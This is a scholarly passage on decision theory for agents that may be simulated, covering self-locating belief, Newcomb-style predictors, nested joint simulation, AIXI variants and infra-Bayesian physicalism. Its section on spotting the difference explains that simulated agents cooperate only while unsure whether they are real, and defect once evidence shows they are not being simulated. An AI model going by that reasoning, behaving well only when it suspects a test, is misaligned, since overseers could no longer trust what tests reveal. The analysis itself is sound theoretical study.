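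This flexibility matters when an agent can tell which copy it is. Cooper and colleagues point out that twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma might wear shoes of different colours. Each would then know which twin she is, and a CDT agent with ordinary self-locating beliefs would defect, even though the shoes don't affect how closely the twins' choices are linked. Similarly, an agent that learns it is not the simulation goes back to taking both boxes. For CDT to give the ex ante optimal answer in such cases, the agent must give some credence to being something it can plainly see it is not.

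Even this flexibility isn't enough when F has a jump. Suppose a predictor leaves an agent a bottle of wine, and has poisoned it if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100, and leaving the bottle 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe, so if it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. So the agent has a reason to drink.

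Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief avoids this. They call a theory reasonable if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to situations that cannot arise under its policy. Their positive results also assume that the agent's copies make any random choices independently of each other.

### When randomizing is best

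Dorothea's best policy was partly random because a majority of simulations decided what her twin would do. Neal finds a similar result in Newcomb's problem. If simulations of people are somewhat unreliable, the predictor may run several to improve its forecast, and a participant may then do best by choosing at random whether to take one box or two.

A made-up example, not Neal's, shows how this can happen. The predictor runs three simulations, each of which reports the wrong choice 10% of the time, and fills the opaque box if at least two report one-boxing. A thirder's credence in being one of the simulations is 3/4. If everyone always takes one box, the other two simulations' reports disagree 18% of the time. In those cases, switching from two boxes to one raises the chance that the box is filled from 10% to 90%. One-boxing in a simulation is therefore worth 0.18 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $144,000.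 Setting 3/4 of that equal to k/4 gives a threshold of k = $432,000.

With $1,000 in the transparent box, the participant should take one box every time. With $800,000 in it, always taking one box earns $972,000 on average, and always taking both earns $828,000. Taking one box about 86% of the time earns more, about $996,000, because an occasional two-box choice in the simulations usually gets outvoted, while the original sometimes collects the extra $800,000. The participant needs to use a private coin or something like it so that the simulations' choices vary independently.

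### When agents run the simulations themselves

The delivery robot's case differs slightly because it has no predictor to influence. Even if the robot wants only real parcels to arrive on time, its choice in a rollout can help by adding to the planner's record. The robot may therefore have a causal reason to take a road it expects to be slower.

Suppose each extra simulated trip over the bridge raises the real robot's chance of making its return journey on time by 1 percentage point, while a real trip over it now would lower the chance of delivering this parcel on time by 5 points. Assume that a late parcel is equally bad on either journey. If the robot is 90% confident that it is in a rollout, taking the bridge has an expected net benefit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points.

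The policy also looks good to someone outside the runs, because nine useful trials are worth more than the loss on one delivery. But if the planner sets the first move in each rollout, as many planners do, it can get the data without making the street robot take the slower road. Self-locating doubt can help an agent act as well as possible under a planner that gives every run the same evidence, but this doesn't justify building a planner that way.

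An agent's doubt about whether it is simulated is more useful when several agents are involved, because a simulation can show one agent what another is likely to do. Kovarik and colleagues use this in the nested Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, which they call recursive joint simulation. At each level, there is a small chance that the device won't run a simulation, and only the real agents' choices produce the payoffs that every agent cares about.

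With a single simulation and no nesting, both agents defect. The real agents know that nobody will see their choices before acting, so they have no reason to cooperate. When simulations are nested, agents no longer know this. Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every simulation they have seen shows only cooperation, and otherwise defect. Then an agent that defects in a simulation causes the agents above it to defect, all the way up to the real ones.

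With Dorothea's payoffs and a refusal chance of 1%, cooperating leads to a real payoff of 3. An agent that defects has a 1% chance of being real and getting 5, and a 99% chance of being simulated and bringing about mutual defection, which has a payoff of 2. The expected payoff of defecting is therefore 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03. With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting as long as the refusal chance is no higher than 1/3.

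### Why nested simulations resemble a repeated game

Kovarik and colleagues prove that recursive joint simulation is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. The agents in the deepest simulation choose first, because everyone above them is waiting for a result. They see no earlier results, the agents one level up see one, and the real agents see all of them. This matches a repeated game, where players in the first round have no history and players in each later round see one more round than before.

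Let s be the chance that the device runs another simulation. Any pair of strategies then has the same expected payoff in the simulation game as in an endless repeated game where each round counts s times as much as the one before. This is because the probability that the simulation game has exactly n + 1 levels, counting reality as one, is sⁿ(1 − s), which is also the weight of round n + 1 in the repeated game once the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

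Because of the equivalence, a group of results known as the folk theorem also applies here. If s is high enough, the agents can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each agent gets more than the others could hold it down to. These combinations include full cooperation, but also very lopsided deals. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect if the other refuses. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

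Kovarik and colleagues nevertheless expect the device to leave everyone better off in practice. People would have to hand their decisions to agents that the device can simulate, and they would presumably do so only if they expected to gain. This gives each person some protection against ending up worse off, although one might still get nearly all the benefit.

A known limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device can run at most three, agents that see three results know they are real and defect. Agents that see two results know that any agent above them will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies down to the deepest level. Cooperation therefore requires that the agents be uncertain how far the nesting could go, unless there really is no limit. Some other games can support better outcomes even with a fixed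 limit.

### What the agents believe about their level

An agent that has seen m results knows how many simulations are below it but not how many levels are above it. Kovarik and colleagues show that its credence in being n levels away from reality should be sⁿ(1 − s), whatever m is. If the chance of refusal (1 − s) is 1%, an agent that has seen no results and one that has seen fifty should both be 1% confident that they are real. A player in the repeated game would give the same probability to there being n more rounds, so the two games also look alike to the agent playing them.

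Thirding and the form of halfing that counts only observers with the agent's evidence both lead to this answer. In Newcomb's problem with the 75% predictor, halfing and thirding differed because the agent could face the same choice with the same evidence in two runs. Here, agents at different levels of one game have always seen different numbers of results, so an agent that knows its number can use ordinary conditional probability.

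The exception is the version of SSA with a wider reference class, which favours shorter games. If a fair coin determines whether a game lasts one round or two, a player who follows this rule and knows it is the first round is only 1/3 confident that there will be a second. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that many people would find this unnatural, especially as the player hasn't forgotten anything. But the dispute between halfing and thirding would return if the agents had to agree to each simulation before it began. An agent would then decide without knowing how many levels were above or below it.

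Because these beliefs are well defined, the case for cooperation avoids much of the controversy over Newcomb's problem. Two similar agents might also cooperate without simulations if each reasoned that the other would probably make the same choice, but a strict causal reasoner would reject that argument. In recursive joint simulation, such a reasoner does have a reason to cooperate, because the other agent may see what it does and respond.

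### What happens if an agent can spot the difference

Cooperation collapses if the agents can always tell reality from simulation. The real agents defect whatever happened in the simulations, and simulated choices no longer affect the payoffs. A partial clue may also be enough to undermine cooperation. With Dorothea's payoffs, an agent gains by defecting once it is more than 1/3 confident that it is real, assuming the other agent still cooperates. If it starts at 1%, evidence fifty times more likely in reality than in a simulation would push it past that point. The faint camera noise that the robot's model reproduced in only 1% of rollouts was stronger evidence than that.

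Kovarik and colleagues note that a capable agent might run a randomly chosen experiment that the simulation's designers hadn't prepared for. They suggest asking whether any agent is advanced enough to do a particular task, yet simple enough to simulate convincingly while it does it.

One of their examples meets that test. Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity if the other does. They let a trusted third party, Cecile, donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Alice and Bob each send her a program that takes the list of earlier simulated donations and returns a number from 0 to 100,000. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts the top-level programs return.

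If Cecile's computer is secure, the programs receive only the list of numbers, so they can't tell whether their answer will move real money. The delivery robot would be much harder to keep in doubt about whether it is in a simulation, because it has a camera, a log and a whole city to compare with its model.

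## What changes if the agent's choice is assumed independent of everything else

In the argument that led a CDT agent to take one box, the agent considered its two possible positions, simulation and original, separately. It ignored what the other run would do, although both runs use the same program and will probably choose alike. An agent that took this into account might decide differently with the same credences.

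Leaving out the other run is one way to treat a choice as independent of the rest of the world. Writers on the subject call such assumptions dualism, independence or the absence of entanglement, and "no-entanglement assumption" covers them all. Three matter for self-simulation:

- *Dualism*: nothing outside the agent depends on the agent, except through the actions it takes.
- *Independent sampling*: copies of the agent share a policy, but each draws its own action from it, like players rolling separate dice.
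- *Fixed copies*: when the agent compares its options, it holds its copies' choices constant.

An agent can make some of these assumptions without the others. Cooper and colleagues study causal agents that assume independent sampling and fixed copies but reject dualism, because a predictor may be running them.

### An agent outside its world

The clearest example of dualism is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a huge class of environments that programs can generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

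AIXI's learning rule guarantees this separation. Each candidate environment ν assigns a probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) to the percepts e (observations and rewards) that follow from the actions a. The actions are inputs, and ν assigns them no probability. After each step, AIXI multiplies the weight of ν by the probability ν assigned to the latest percept, so AIXI's choice of action is never evidence about which environment it is in.

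A dualist agent, which assumes its choice is independent of everything else, gives no credence to being one of the robot's rollouts. It can suspect that its camera images come from a model of a city, since a program could generate them, but it still believes that it is outside the model, choosing the actions. AIXI, an agent of this kind, is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains an exact copy of it. A dualist robot would treat its nine rollouts as calculations about a bridge and would never consider which run it was in.

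Dualism is harmless when the agent's surroundings respond only to its actions, as when a chess opponent sees only its moves. It is false when a predictor has run the agent's code, when copies of the agent act elsewhere, or when something in the world can rewrite the agent's program. Experience may not reveal the mistake. Over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, AIXI could learn that the opaque box is full whenever it takes only that box. It would then have good reason to take one box, but it would treat its choice as the cause of the money.

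### Copies that share a policy but not a coin

An agent that accepts that the world may contain copies of it needs to know how closely their actions match. If the copies sample their actions independently, two that each take one box with probability 0.9 will sometimes choose differently. A simulation then shares the agent's policy but not necessarily its action, and the agent can wonder whether it is about to choose as the simulation or as the original.

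Cooper and colleagues need this independence assumption to show that a CDT agent can accept the ex ante optimal policy. Suppose the agent shifts its policy slightly, so that each of two copies has a small probability ε of acting differently. If the copies randomize independently, both change with probability ε², which is negligible compared with ε. The effect of the shift is then the sum of the effects of changing one copy at a time, which is what a CDT agent calculates. If the copies share a source of randomness, they change together with probability ε, and adding the effects of the single changes can give the wrong total.

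Cooper and colleagues give an example where this happens. An agent may pay $1 to take box 1 or box 2, or take neither for free. A predictor has simulated the agent once. If the simulation took a box, the predictor put $3 in the other one, and if it took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a box at random. If the agent and the simulation randomize independently, the best policy is to toss a coin to choose a box, which finds the money half the time and earns 50 cents on average. If their random draws always match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither.

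A CDT agent will not stick to that policy. If it expects every run to take neither box, each box has an even chance of containing $3. Paying $1 for one then has an expected gain of 50 cents if the agent is the original, and makes no difference if it is the simulation. Other expectations about the runs don't help, because whichever box the simulation is less likely to take has at least an even chance of holding the money. Changing the agent's self-locating credences doesn't solve this either, as long as it gives some credence to being the original.

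Software copies often violate independent sampling unless someone prevents it. Most programs produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same stored number, called a seed. If the planner copies the robot's memory into each rollout, seed included, all ten runs may get the same coin toss. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, Dorothea's best policy was to cooperate about 88% of the time, which earned her about 2.19. If she and her simulations shared a seed, every policy would earn about 2.08, because the three simulations in each group would always make the same choice. A designer can give each rollout a different seed, but cannot make an outside predictor do so.

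A predictor with the source code might also calculate the agent's probabilities directly instead of sampling its actions. The agent could then suppose that, if it is the prediction, it is choosing a whole policy at once. Cooper and colleagues test this on a version of the two-box game in which an agent following the best policy takes a box only about 4.6% of the time, and about 79% of those times it takes the same box. An agent that favoured box 1 in this way would conclude that it should take box 2 with certainty, whether it was the original or the prediction. It could never settle on the best policy, so Cooper and colleagues consider only choices of single actions.

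### Counting the same choice twice

An agent that treats its copies' choices as independent of its own can believe it may be a simulation, but it assumes it controls only the run it is in. Evidential decision theory drops this assumption, so whichever run the agent is in, its decision to take one box is evidence that the other run also takes one box.

The predictor with 75% accuracy simulates the agent only if its coin lands tails, and the transparent box again holds k dollars. Whether the two runs share a seed makes no difference, because the simulation's choice determines whether the agent gets the $1,000,000 and the original's choice determines whether it gives up the k dollars, whatever the other run does.

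With its copy held fixed, the agent takes one box if k is below about $333,333 by halfing or $500,000 by thirding, as calculated earlier. The figures for linked choices are new arithmetic based on the same example. On heads there is no simulation, so taking one box simply costs k. On tails both runs take one box, which brings in $1,000,000 and costs k. This is true whether the agent is the simulation or the original, so only its credence in tails matters:

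- by halfing, the advantage of one-boxing is ½ × ($1,000,000 − k) − ½ × k = $500,000 − k;
- by thirding, it is ⅔ × ($1,000,000 − k) − ⅓ × k ≈ $666,667 − k.

The agent takes one box if k is below these amounts:

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Copies held fixed (CDT) | $333,333 | $500,000 |
| Copies linked (EDT) | $500,000 | $666,667 |

The ex ante optimal policy switches from taking one box to taking both when k rises above $500,000, and two of the four combinations switch at the same point. A linked thirder keeps taking one box at higher values of k because it counts the tails outcome twice. Thirding gives tails double weight because the agent makes two choices there, and linking then credits each choice with the result of the whole round. But the predictor fills only one box, and the agent collects the money only once. With k at $600,000, a linked thirder takes one box and earns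 $750,000 on average, when taking both would have earned $850,000.

A halfer that holds its copy fixed makes the opposite mistake. It gives tails a single weight, divides that weight between the two runs, and credits each run only with the effect of its own choice. The tails outcome then counts for half of what it should. In general, if the agent counts a tails round c times for every time it counts a heads round, it switches where c × ($1,000,000 − k) = k, which gives

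k = $1,000,000 × c / (1 + c).

Setting c to ½, 1 and 2 gives the three amounts in the table, and only c = 1 matches the ex ante policy.

The errors grow with the number of copies. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs nine simulations, the same number as the robot's rollouts, and follows one at random. The ex ante threshold is still $500,000, but a linked thirder now takes one box up to about $909,000, while a halfer that holds its copies fixed does so only up to about $91,000.

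The table also shows that an agent's behaviour does not always reveal its beliefs. An engineer who sees a program switch at exactly $500,000 cannot tell whether it is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, even though the two assign different probabilities to being the simulation.

### Deciding without asking which copy one is

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* responds to this ambiguity by leaving out self-locating probabilities. His agent uses the ordinary probability of each world (1/2 for a fair coin), its preferences, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. He illustrates the method with Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it.

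The answer depends on what she cares about. If she wants to raise money for a cause, she should count both of the coupons she will buy on tails and the one she will buy on heads. At a price of £x, her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to about 67p, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, the second coupon adds nothing to the average. Her expected gain is then ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay up to 50p, as a halfer would.

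Selfishness is harder to define. In Armstrong's example, the two copies are called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads only one of them exists, each equally likely to be the one. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the world where Snow White exists alone. Her expected gain is ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x, so she pays up to 67p. If she also counts a psychologically identical Snow White as herself when nobody else exists, she pays only up to 50p.

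The dispute about reference classes has a counterpart here. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes ten other people, her limit rises from 50p to about 65p. It approaches 67p as the population grows, just as SSA's answer approaches SIA's when the reference class grows. Beauty still has to decide whose welfare counts, but this looks more like an ordinary question about her values than a question about a hidden fact of probability.

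For an agent that wants real money from the 75% predictor, Armstrong's method gives the ex ante threshold of $500,000. On tails, Beauty buys two separate coupons and both pay out, but the predictor fills only one box. The agent therefore has no payoff to double, and it never forms a second credence that could count the tails outcome again.

Armstrong extends the method to agents that aren't identical using "linkings", which restrict the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both believe they will choose alike. Each then does better by cooperating, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, each does better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

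Armstrong points out that causal reasoning also rests on a self-confirming linking. If each player assumes that the other will decide as if their choices were independent, both defect, and neither sees evidence against the assumption. Agents that share the assumption of fixed copies can therefore keep it however much experience they gain, even though they would all be better off giving it up. Armstrong's agent instead adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

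He doesn't claim that this is the ideal decision theory, only that it allows certain gains. Agents that differ may disagree about how to divide those gains, a problem he sets aside. His results for selfish agents also require that agents decide alike in any two situations with the same linked choices and the same results for each agent, a principle that a causal reasoner could reject. The method also takes the agent's values as given, so the robot can use it to decide how to pursue parcels but not whether simulated parcels are worth having.

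### Can an agent keep both EDT and thirding?

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that double counting is not a good reason to change one's beliefs. The usual case against a linked thirder is a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, before the experiment, Beauty can take a bet that pays her $17 on heads and costs her $14 on tails. At each waking, she can take another that costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. (Briggs's bets include a small adjustable sum, set here at $1.)

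The Sunday bet is favourable at even odds. When Beauty wakes, she is a thirder, so she is 2/3 confident in tails. Using EDT, she reasons that if the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting on both days and winning $12. The second bet therefore seems to be worth ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67. But if she takes every bet, she loses $2 however the coin lands. A linked halfer or a causal thirder would refuse the second bet.

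DiGiovanni replies that what Beauty should do depends on whether she can commit in advance. If she can, she will commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet and so avoid a certain loss. If she can't, she has a new decision to make when she wakes. By then one of the two worlds doesn't exist, and she has reason to think the real one is probably the tails world, where her choice counts twice. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong with taking both facts into account.

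The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises another objection. Suppose an agent is 50% confident in a mathematical statement and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator reports that the statement is true. Christiano thinks it would clearly be a mistake to bet at odds that imply 99.9% confidence, but an EDT agent that updates on the report and cares about its copies may do so. Suppose there are 100 copies and exactly one gets the wrong answer. A copy that sees "true" becomes 99% confident. It then reasons that 99 copies win this bet if the statement is true, while only one loses if it is false. Multiplying these two 99-to-1 ratios gives odds of 9,801 to 1.

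In the same example, an agent could avoid this by refusing to update, ruling out only the worlds in which nobody has its evidence. Someone sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the agent would stay at 50%. It would still bet at the right odds of 99 to 1, but it would have learned nothing about the statement from an almost perfectly reliable calculator. That is strange as an account of belief, and it supports DiGiovanni's view that beliefs need to be justified separately from the bets they lead to.

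DiGiovanni also notes that the objections depend on the agent's values, since they assume that it cares about its copies' winnings as much as its own. The 75% predictor case supports this. Suppose each run wants only the money it will receive itself, so that a simulation has nothing to gain. A linked thirder then values one-boxing at −k/3 for heads, plus ($1,000,000 − k)/3 for being the original on tails, plus nothing for being the simulation. Its threshold is $500,000, which is the ex ante answer, while a linked halfer's falls to $333,333. If agents should pick a counting rule to suit their bets, an altruist and an egoist with the same evidence would need different beliefs about a coin. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject where beliefs should depend on values in this way.

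Refusing to update also doesn't always protect an EDT agent from a guaranteed loss. DiGiovanni cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which agents plausibly make the same decisions despite having different evidence. An agent in such a case might count only the copies that share its evidence and overlook others that make the same choices.

These replies are good reasons not to tailor an agent's credences to its decision theory. They are weaker reasons for someone building a robot to make it a linked thirder. An engineer chooses the robot's decision rule before it reaches any fork, and at that stage DiGiovanni also favours committing to the policy with the best expected result. The robot could hold whatever credences fit its evidence, as long as its choices follow that policy.

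### Agents that predict their own actions

Dropping dualism might seem to require only that an agent include itself in its model of the world. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced as a variant of AIXI, shows that prediction alone is not enough. AIXI plans by searching through possible futures. Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead and relies for the rest on a prediction of its own behaviour. After a history h, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

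Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_ν w(ν | h) Q(a; π, ν, h).

Here Q is the agent's expected reward if it takes action a in environment ν and then follows policy π. The agent doesn't know for certain which policy it follows, so it gives each candidate policy a weight ω. It also gives each environment a weight w. As it watches itself act, it gets better at predicting its own behaviour, including the small improvement it makes each time it picks the best available action.

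Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, as long as a single unusual action doesn't leave it in situations it handles much worse than usual. They conjecture that this condition normally holds. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three of five environments and tied in the other two.

But Self-AIXI still assumes that the agent and its environment are independent. Its actions change only the weights ω, and its percepts change only the weights w. If a Self-AIXI robot noticed that it chose the bridge more often than it had expected, it would learn something about itself but nothing about a second robot with the same program.

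Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, removes this barrier by treating actions and percepts as one sequence produced by the same rules. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own action well, so the agent's choice becomes evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a form of evidential decision theory.

In a made-up example, an agent with Dorothea's payoffs plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. It thinks it equally likely that each of them cooperates with probability 95% or that each does so with probability 5%. A dualist gives the twin a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it does itself, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting, and it defects. For a joint agent, cooperating raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 95% and the twin's chance of cooperating to 90.5%. It expects about 2.7 from cooperating and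 2.3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

However, the joint agent cooperates only if the link is strong. If the two probabilities were 90% and 10%, it would expect 2.46 from cooperating and 2.54 from defecting, so it would defect. With these payoffs, it cooperates only if it is more than 5/6 confident that the twin will match its choice.

When an agent learns from its own actions, strange actions can distort its view of its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never becomes reliable at predicting this echo. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. If the model's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the model eventually learns to predict any computable deterministic environment, whatever the agent does.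 Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a broader theory in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. They argue that agents often resemble each other for ordinary reasons, such as sharing a base model or having found similar solutions to the same task. An agent can then use its knowledge of itself to predict the others, and its own choice to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too.

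They also prove that, under a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, so independence is an unusual assumption for anyone who prefers simple hypotheses. Suppose, for example, that a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the world takes 500. A universe that contains the agent and a twin takes only slightly more than 1,500 bits, because one description of the policy serves for both. If a stranger with an equally complex policy replaces the twin, the universe takes about 2,500. The prior therefore gives the twin about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as any particular stranger, whereas Self-AIXI's separate weights would be equal for the two. A twin still isn't certain, because there are vastly more possible strangers than twins, and the proof doesn't guarantee a link strong enough to change a decision.

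An agent can learn reliably in this way only if its hypotheses include the true universe, including the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves use the device. They show that their agents then come close to an equilibrium in which each responds as well as possible given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs might still be wrong about choices that no agent makes. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its twin never finds out what the twin would have done if the agent had defected.

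The nine rollouts fit into a theory of this kind because they are parts of the universe that run the robot's policy. The robot can infer from its own choice what the rollouts will do and use that in its decision, without giving any credence to being one of them.

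## A formal test of which computations the world runs

The robot needs to know which parts of the world run its policy before it can use its own choice as evidence about the rollouts. The examples so far have stipulated which parts do. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel offer a mathematical test to determine this. They conclude that an agent that runs simulations of itself "should expect to experience those simulations", unless a no-entanglement assumption rules this out. Kosoy has since renamed the framework formal computational realism. She considers a physical theory meaningless unless it is combined with beliefs about what programs output.

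The motivation is a weakness of Cartesian agents. Their theories have to predict observations, so besides the laws of physics they need "bridge rules" that locate the camera in the universe and turn particles into pixels. This makes some absurd theories look simple. If someone throws a towel over the robot's camera, the theory that physics changes whenever every pixel is black is only slightly longer than the ordinary one. Kosoy and Appel imagine a hostile superintelligence in a hypothetical universe exploiting the same weakness by simulating the agent so that a very short bridge rule locates it there. Once the agent is almost certain that it is in the simulation, the superintelligence makes the simulation depart from reality at a moment chosen to get the agent to do something irreversible. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a theory describes the universe from outside, and the agent has to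 find itself in it. Hostile hypotheses remain possible but lose the advantage of a shorter bridge rule.

### Program outputs and physical records

The framework starts with a finite list of programs. The set Γ contains every possible combination of their outputs, and each element y of Γ is one such combination. The set Φ contains the possible states of the physical universe, where a state can cover all of history. A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about the programs' outputs and the physical state. As in Kosoy's work on copying, this belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst of them.

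A tiny example world contains two programs, A and B, which each output 0 or 1, and one physical object, a lamp. The table shows two ways the lamp could depend on the programs.

| Output of A | Output of B | Lamp that copies A | Lamp that compares A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | Lit |
| 0 | 1 | Off | Off |
| 1 | 0 | Lit | Off |
| 1 | 1 | Lit | Lit |

Suppose the agent has no idea what A and B output, and that the lamp copies A and is lit. Changing A's output would turn the lamp off, but changing B's output would not affect it. The lamp therefore records what A does, and the world runs A but may or may not run B.

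The bridge transform makes this precise. To each pair of outputs y and physical state x, it adds a set α of the output assignments that the physical facts leave open, including the true one. Writing A's output before B's, α can be {10, 11} when the copying lamp is lit. A distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed belief if y always lies in α and, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

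pr[χ(s × id)θ] ∈ Θ.

The function s replaces the true outputs with other outputs and leaves α and x unchanged. The factor χ removes any case where the new outputs fall outside α, and pr then drops α from the description. The original hypothesis must allow every case that remains. If α included 00, for example, s could change A's output to 0 while the lamp stayed lit, which the hypothesis forbids.

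Records can also be unreliable. Suppose A is the only program, and the lamp is lit 90% of the time if A outputs 1 and 20% of the time if it outputs 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.3, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two possible outputs and no prior belief about which is correct, the probability that the world does not run the program is at most this overlap, so the agent should be at least 70% confident that A is running.

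The test requires the agent to be uncertain about the outputs in a way that no single probability distribution captures. Kosoy says that with an ordinary probability distribution, the transform would more or less count every program as always running. For example, an agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals has no other output to try, so the universe counts as running 2 + 2.

The test looks subjective because its answer depends on what the agent already believes. Kosoy and Appel suggest in reply that an agent is part of the universe, so once it learns a fact, the universe contains a record of that fact. Anyone who knows that the agent is rational and will learn the fact should agree that the record exists. Kosoy and Appel offer this as a sketch, and they would like theorems showing when two agents must agree about which computations are running.

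### Why a list of running programs is not enough

When the lamp that compares A and B is lit, α can be {00, 11}. Changing one output alone would turn the lamp off, but changing both would leave it lit, so the lamp shows that A and B agree without showing what either outputs. A list of running programs can't represent this, because including both would imply that their individual outputs are recorded, while leaving them out would omit their agreement. Kosoy and Appel call this kind of connection "entanglement" between computations.

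They also allow for "partial realization". If a program chooses between the bridge, the long way and waiting, and a lamp lights for any choice except waiting, a lit lamp rules out waiting but does not show which of the other two the program chose. A plain list cannot represent a partly recorded program, so the framework tracks α instead.

A planner's stored value estimate is probably a case of both, because it constrains many of the robot's possible actions together without revealing any one of them. A rollout that calls the real policy reveals a single action, because the chip would have held a different action if the policy had chosen differently. Deleting the rollout afterwards doesn't change this, because the physical state can include the chip's whole history.

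The test also seems to count some predictions that involve no simulation. Suppose an engineer works out from the robot's code and inputs that it will take the bridge, and writes this down. If the robot is still unsure of its own choice, it should think that the note would have been different if its program's output had been different. By this standard, the world runs the robot's program on those inputs wherever such a note exists. Anyone who objected earlier that an agent cannot find itself in a table lookup will object here too.

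### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program G that takes a history h of actions and observations and outputs the next action. Since a program can work with its own source code, G can appear in the agent's hypotheses. If the world runs G on h, the agent exists and observes h.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent wondering whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two ways it could respond to seeing one, such as lifting its left hand or its right. If the physical universe would look different depending on the response, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Otherwise, the hypothesis does not predict this, because nothing in the universe depends on how the agent would respond to a red room.

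The test does not count copies. Recording a fact about G twice does not change α, so ten runs on identical inputs have the same status as one. Bostrom used his divided wires to find a rule for counting runs, but Kosoy told Filan that similar cases show the number of copies is not well defined.

If all ten of the robot's runs receive the same inputs up to the fork, they make up a single realized history, and the framework doesn't give the robot any credence, such as 0.9, that it is in a rollout. Once the traffic differs, the histories separate, and all of them are realized. The framework doesn't determine which one the robot will find itself in. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a Cartesian agent might need to add a "theory of epiphenomena" to predict this. The claim that the robot should expect to experience its simulations therefore means that they belong among its experiences, without assigning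 a probability to its finding itself on the simulated bridge.

### Which memories the agent can trust

To compare policies, the agent supposes that G follows each one in turn and works out what would happen. The simplest method applies this supposition to every input G could receive. Kosoy and Appel reject this method because it would make the agent responsible for copies that someone had started with fake memories. An agent that must plan for such copies cannot rely on its memory, so it cannot learn.

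They hold the agent responsible for its choice after a history h only if the world also ran G on every earlier part of h, and the actions in h are the ones G chose. In symbols, if h begins with a history g followed by an action a, G must output a on g in every assignment in α. The agent's computer must also have reported the outputs of other programs correctly. The agent treats runs that fail these conditions as part of its surroundings, which it can study but does not control.

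A memory can be "real" in this sense even if it comes from a simulation. If a tester simulates a flood frame by frame, with the robot's program responding throughout, the resulting memory is real. But if the tester starts a rollout with a memory of a flood that no run of the program ever observed, the robot takes no responsibility for what that rollout does.

An ordinary rollout also passes, although it began only a moment ago, because it starts from the street robot's log, and the street robot has already been through everything in that log. Kosoy told Filan that the continuity is logical, not physical, so a gap such as sleep or an anaesthetic doesn't break it if the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

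If the robot's made-up planning record reports nine rewards and some of them are wrong, the computer has misreported the output of a program, so the robot takes no responsibility for what a rollout with that record does at the fork. The same conditions determine which histories count towards a selfish agent's loss, so the trip that follows is also left out of the loss. Designers who wanted the rollout to count would have to fill the record with correct results. The examples below assume that they do, and that the record reaches the robot as a single observation.

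Kosoy and Appel describe the condition as tentative. They had not proved that agents who follow it learn well. Kosoy told Filan she expected such a proof to show that if a harmless experiment could reveal which universe an agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) reports that its theorems hold with or without the condition, so they give no reason to prefer either version.

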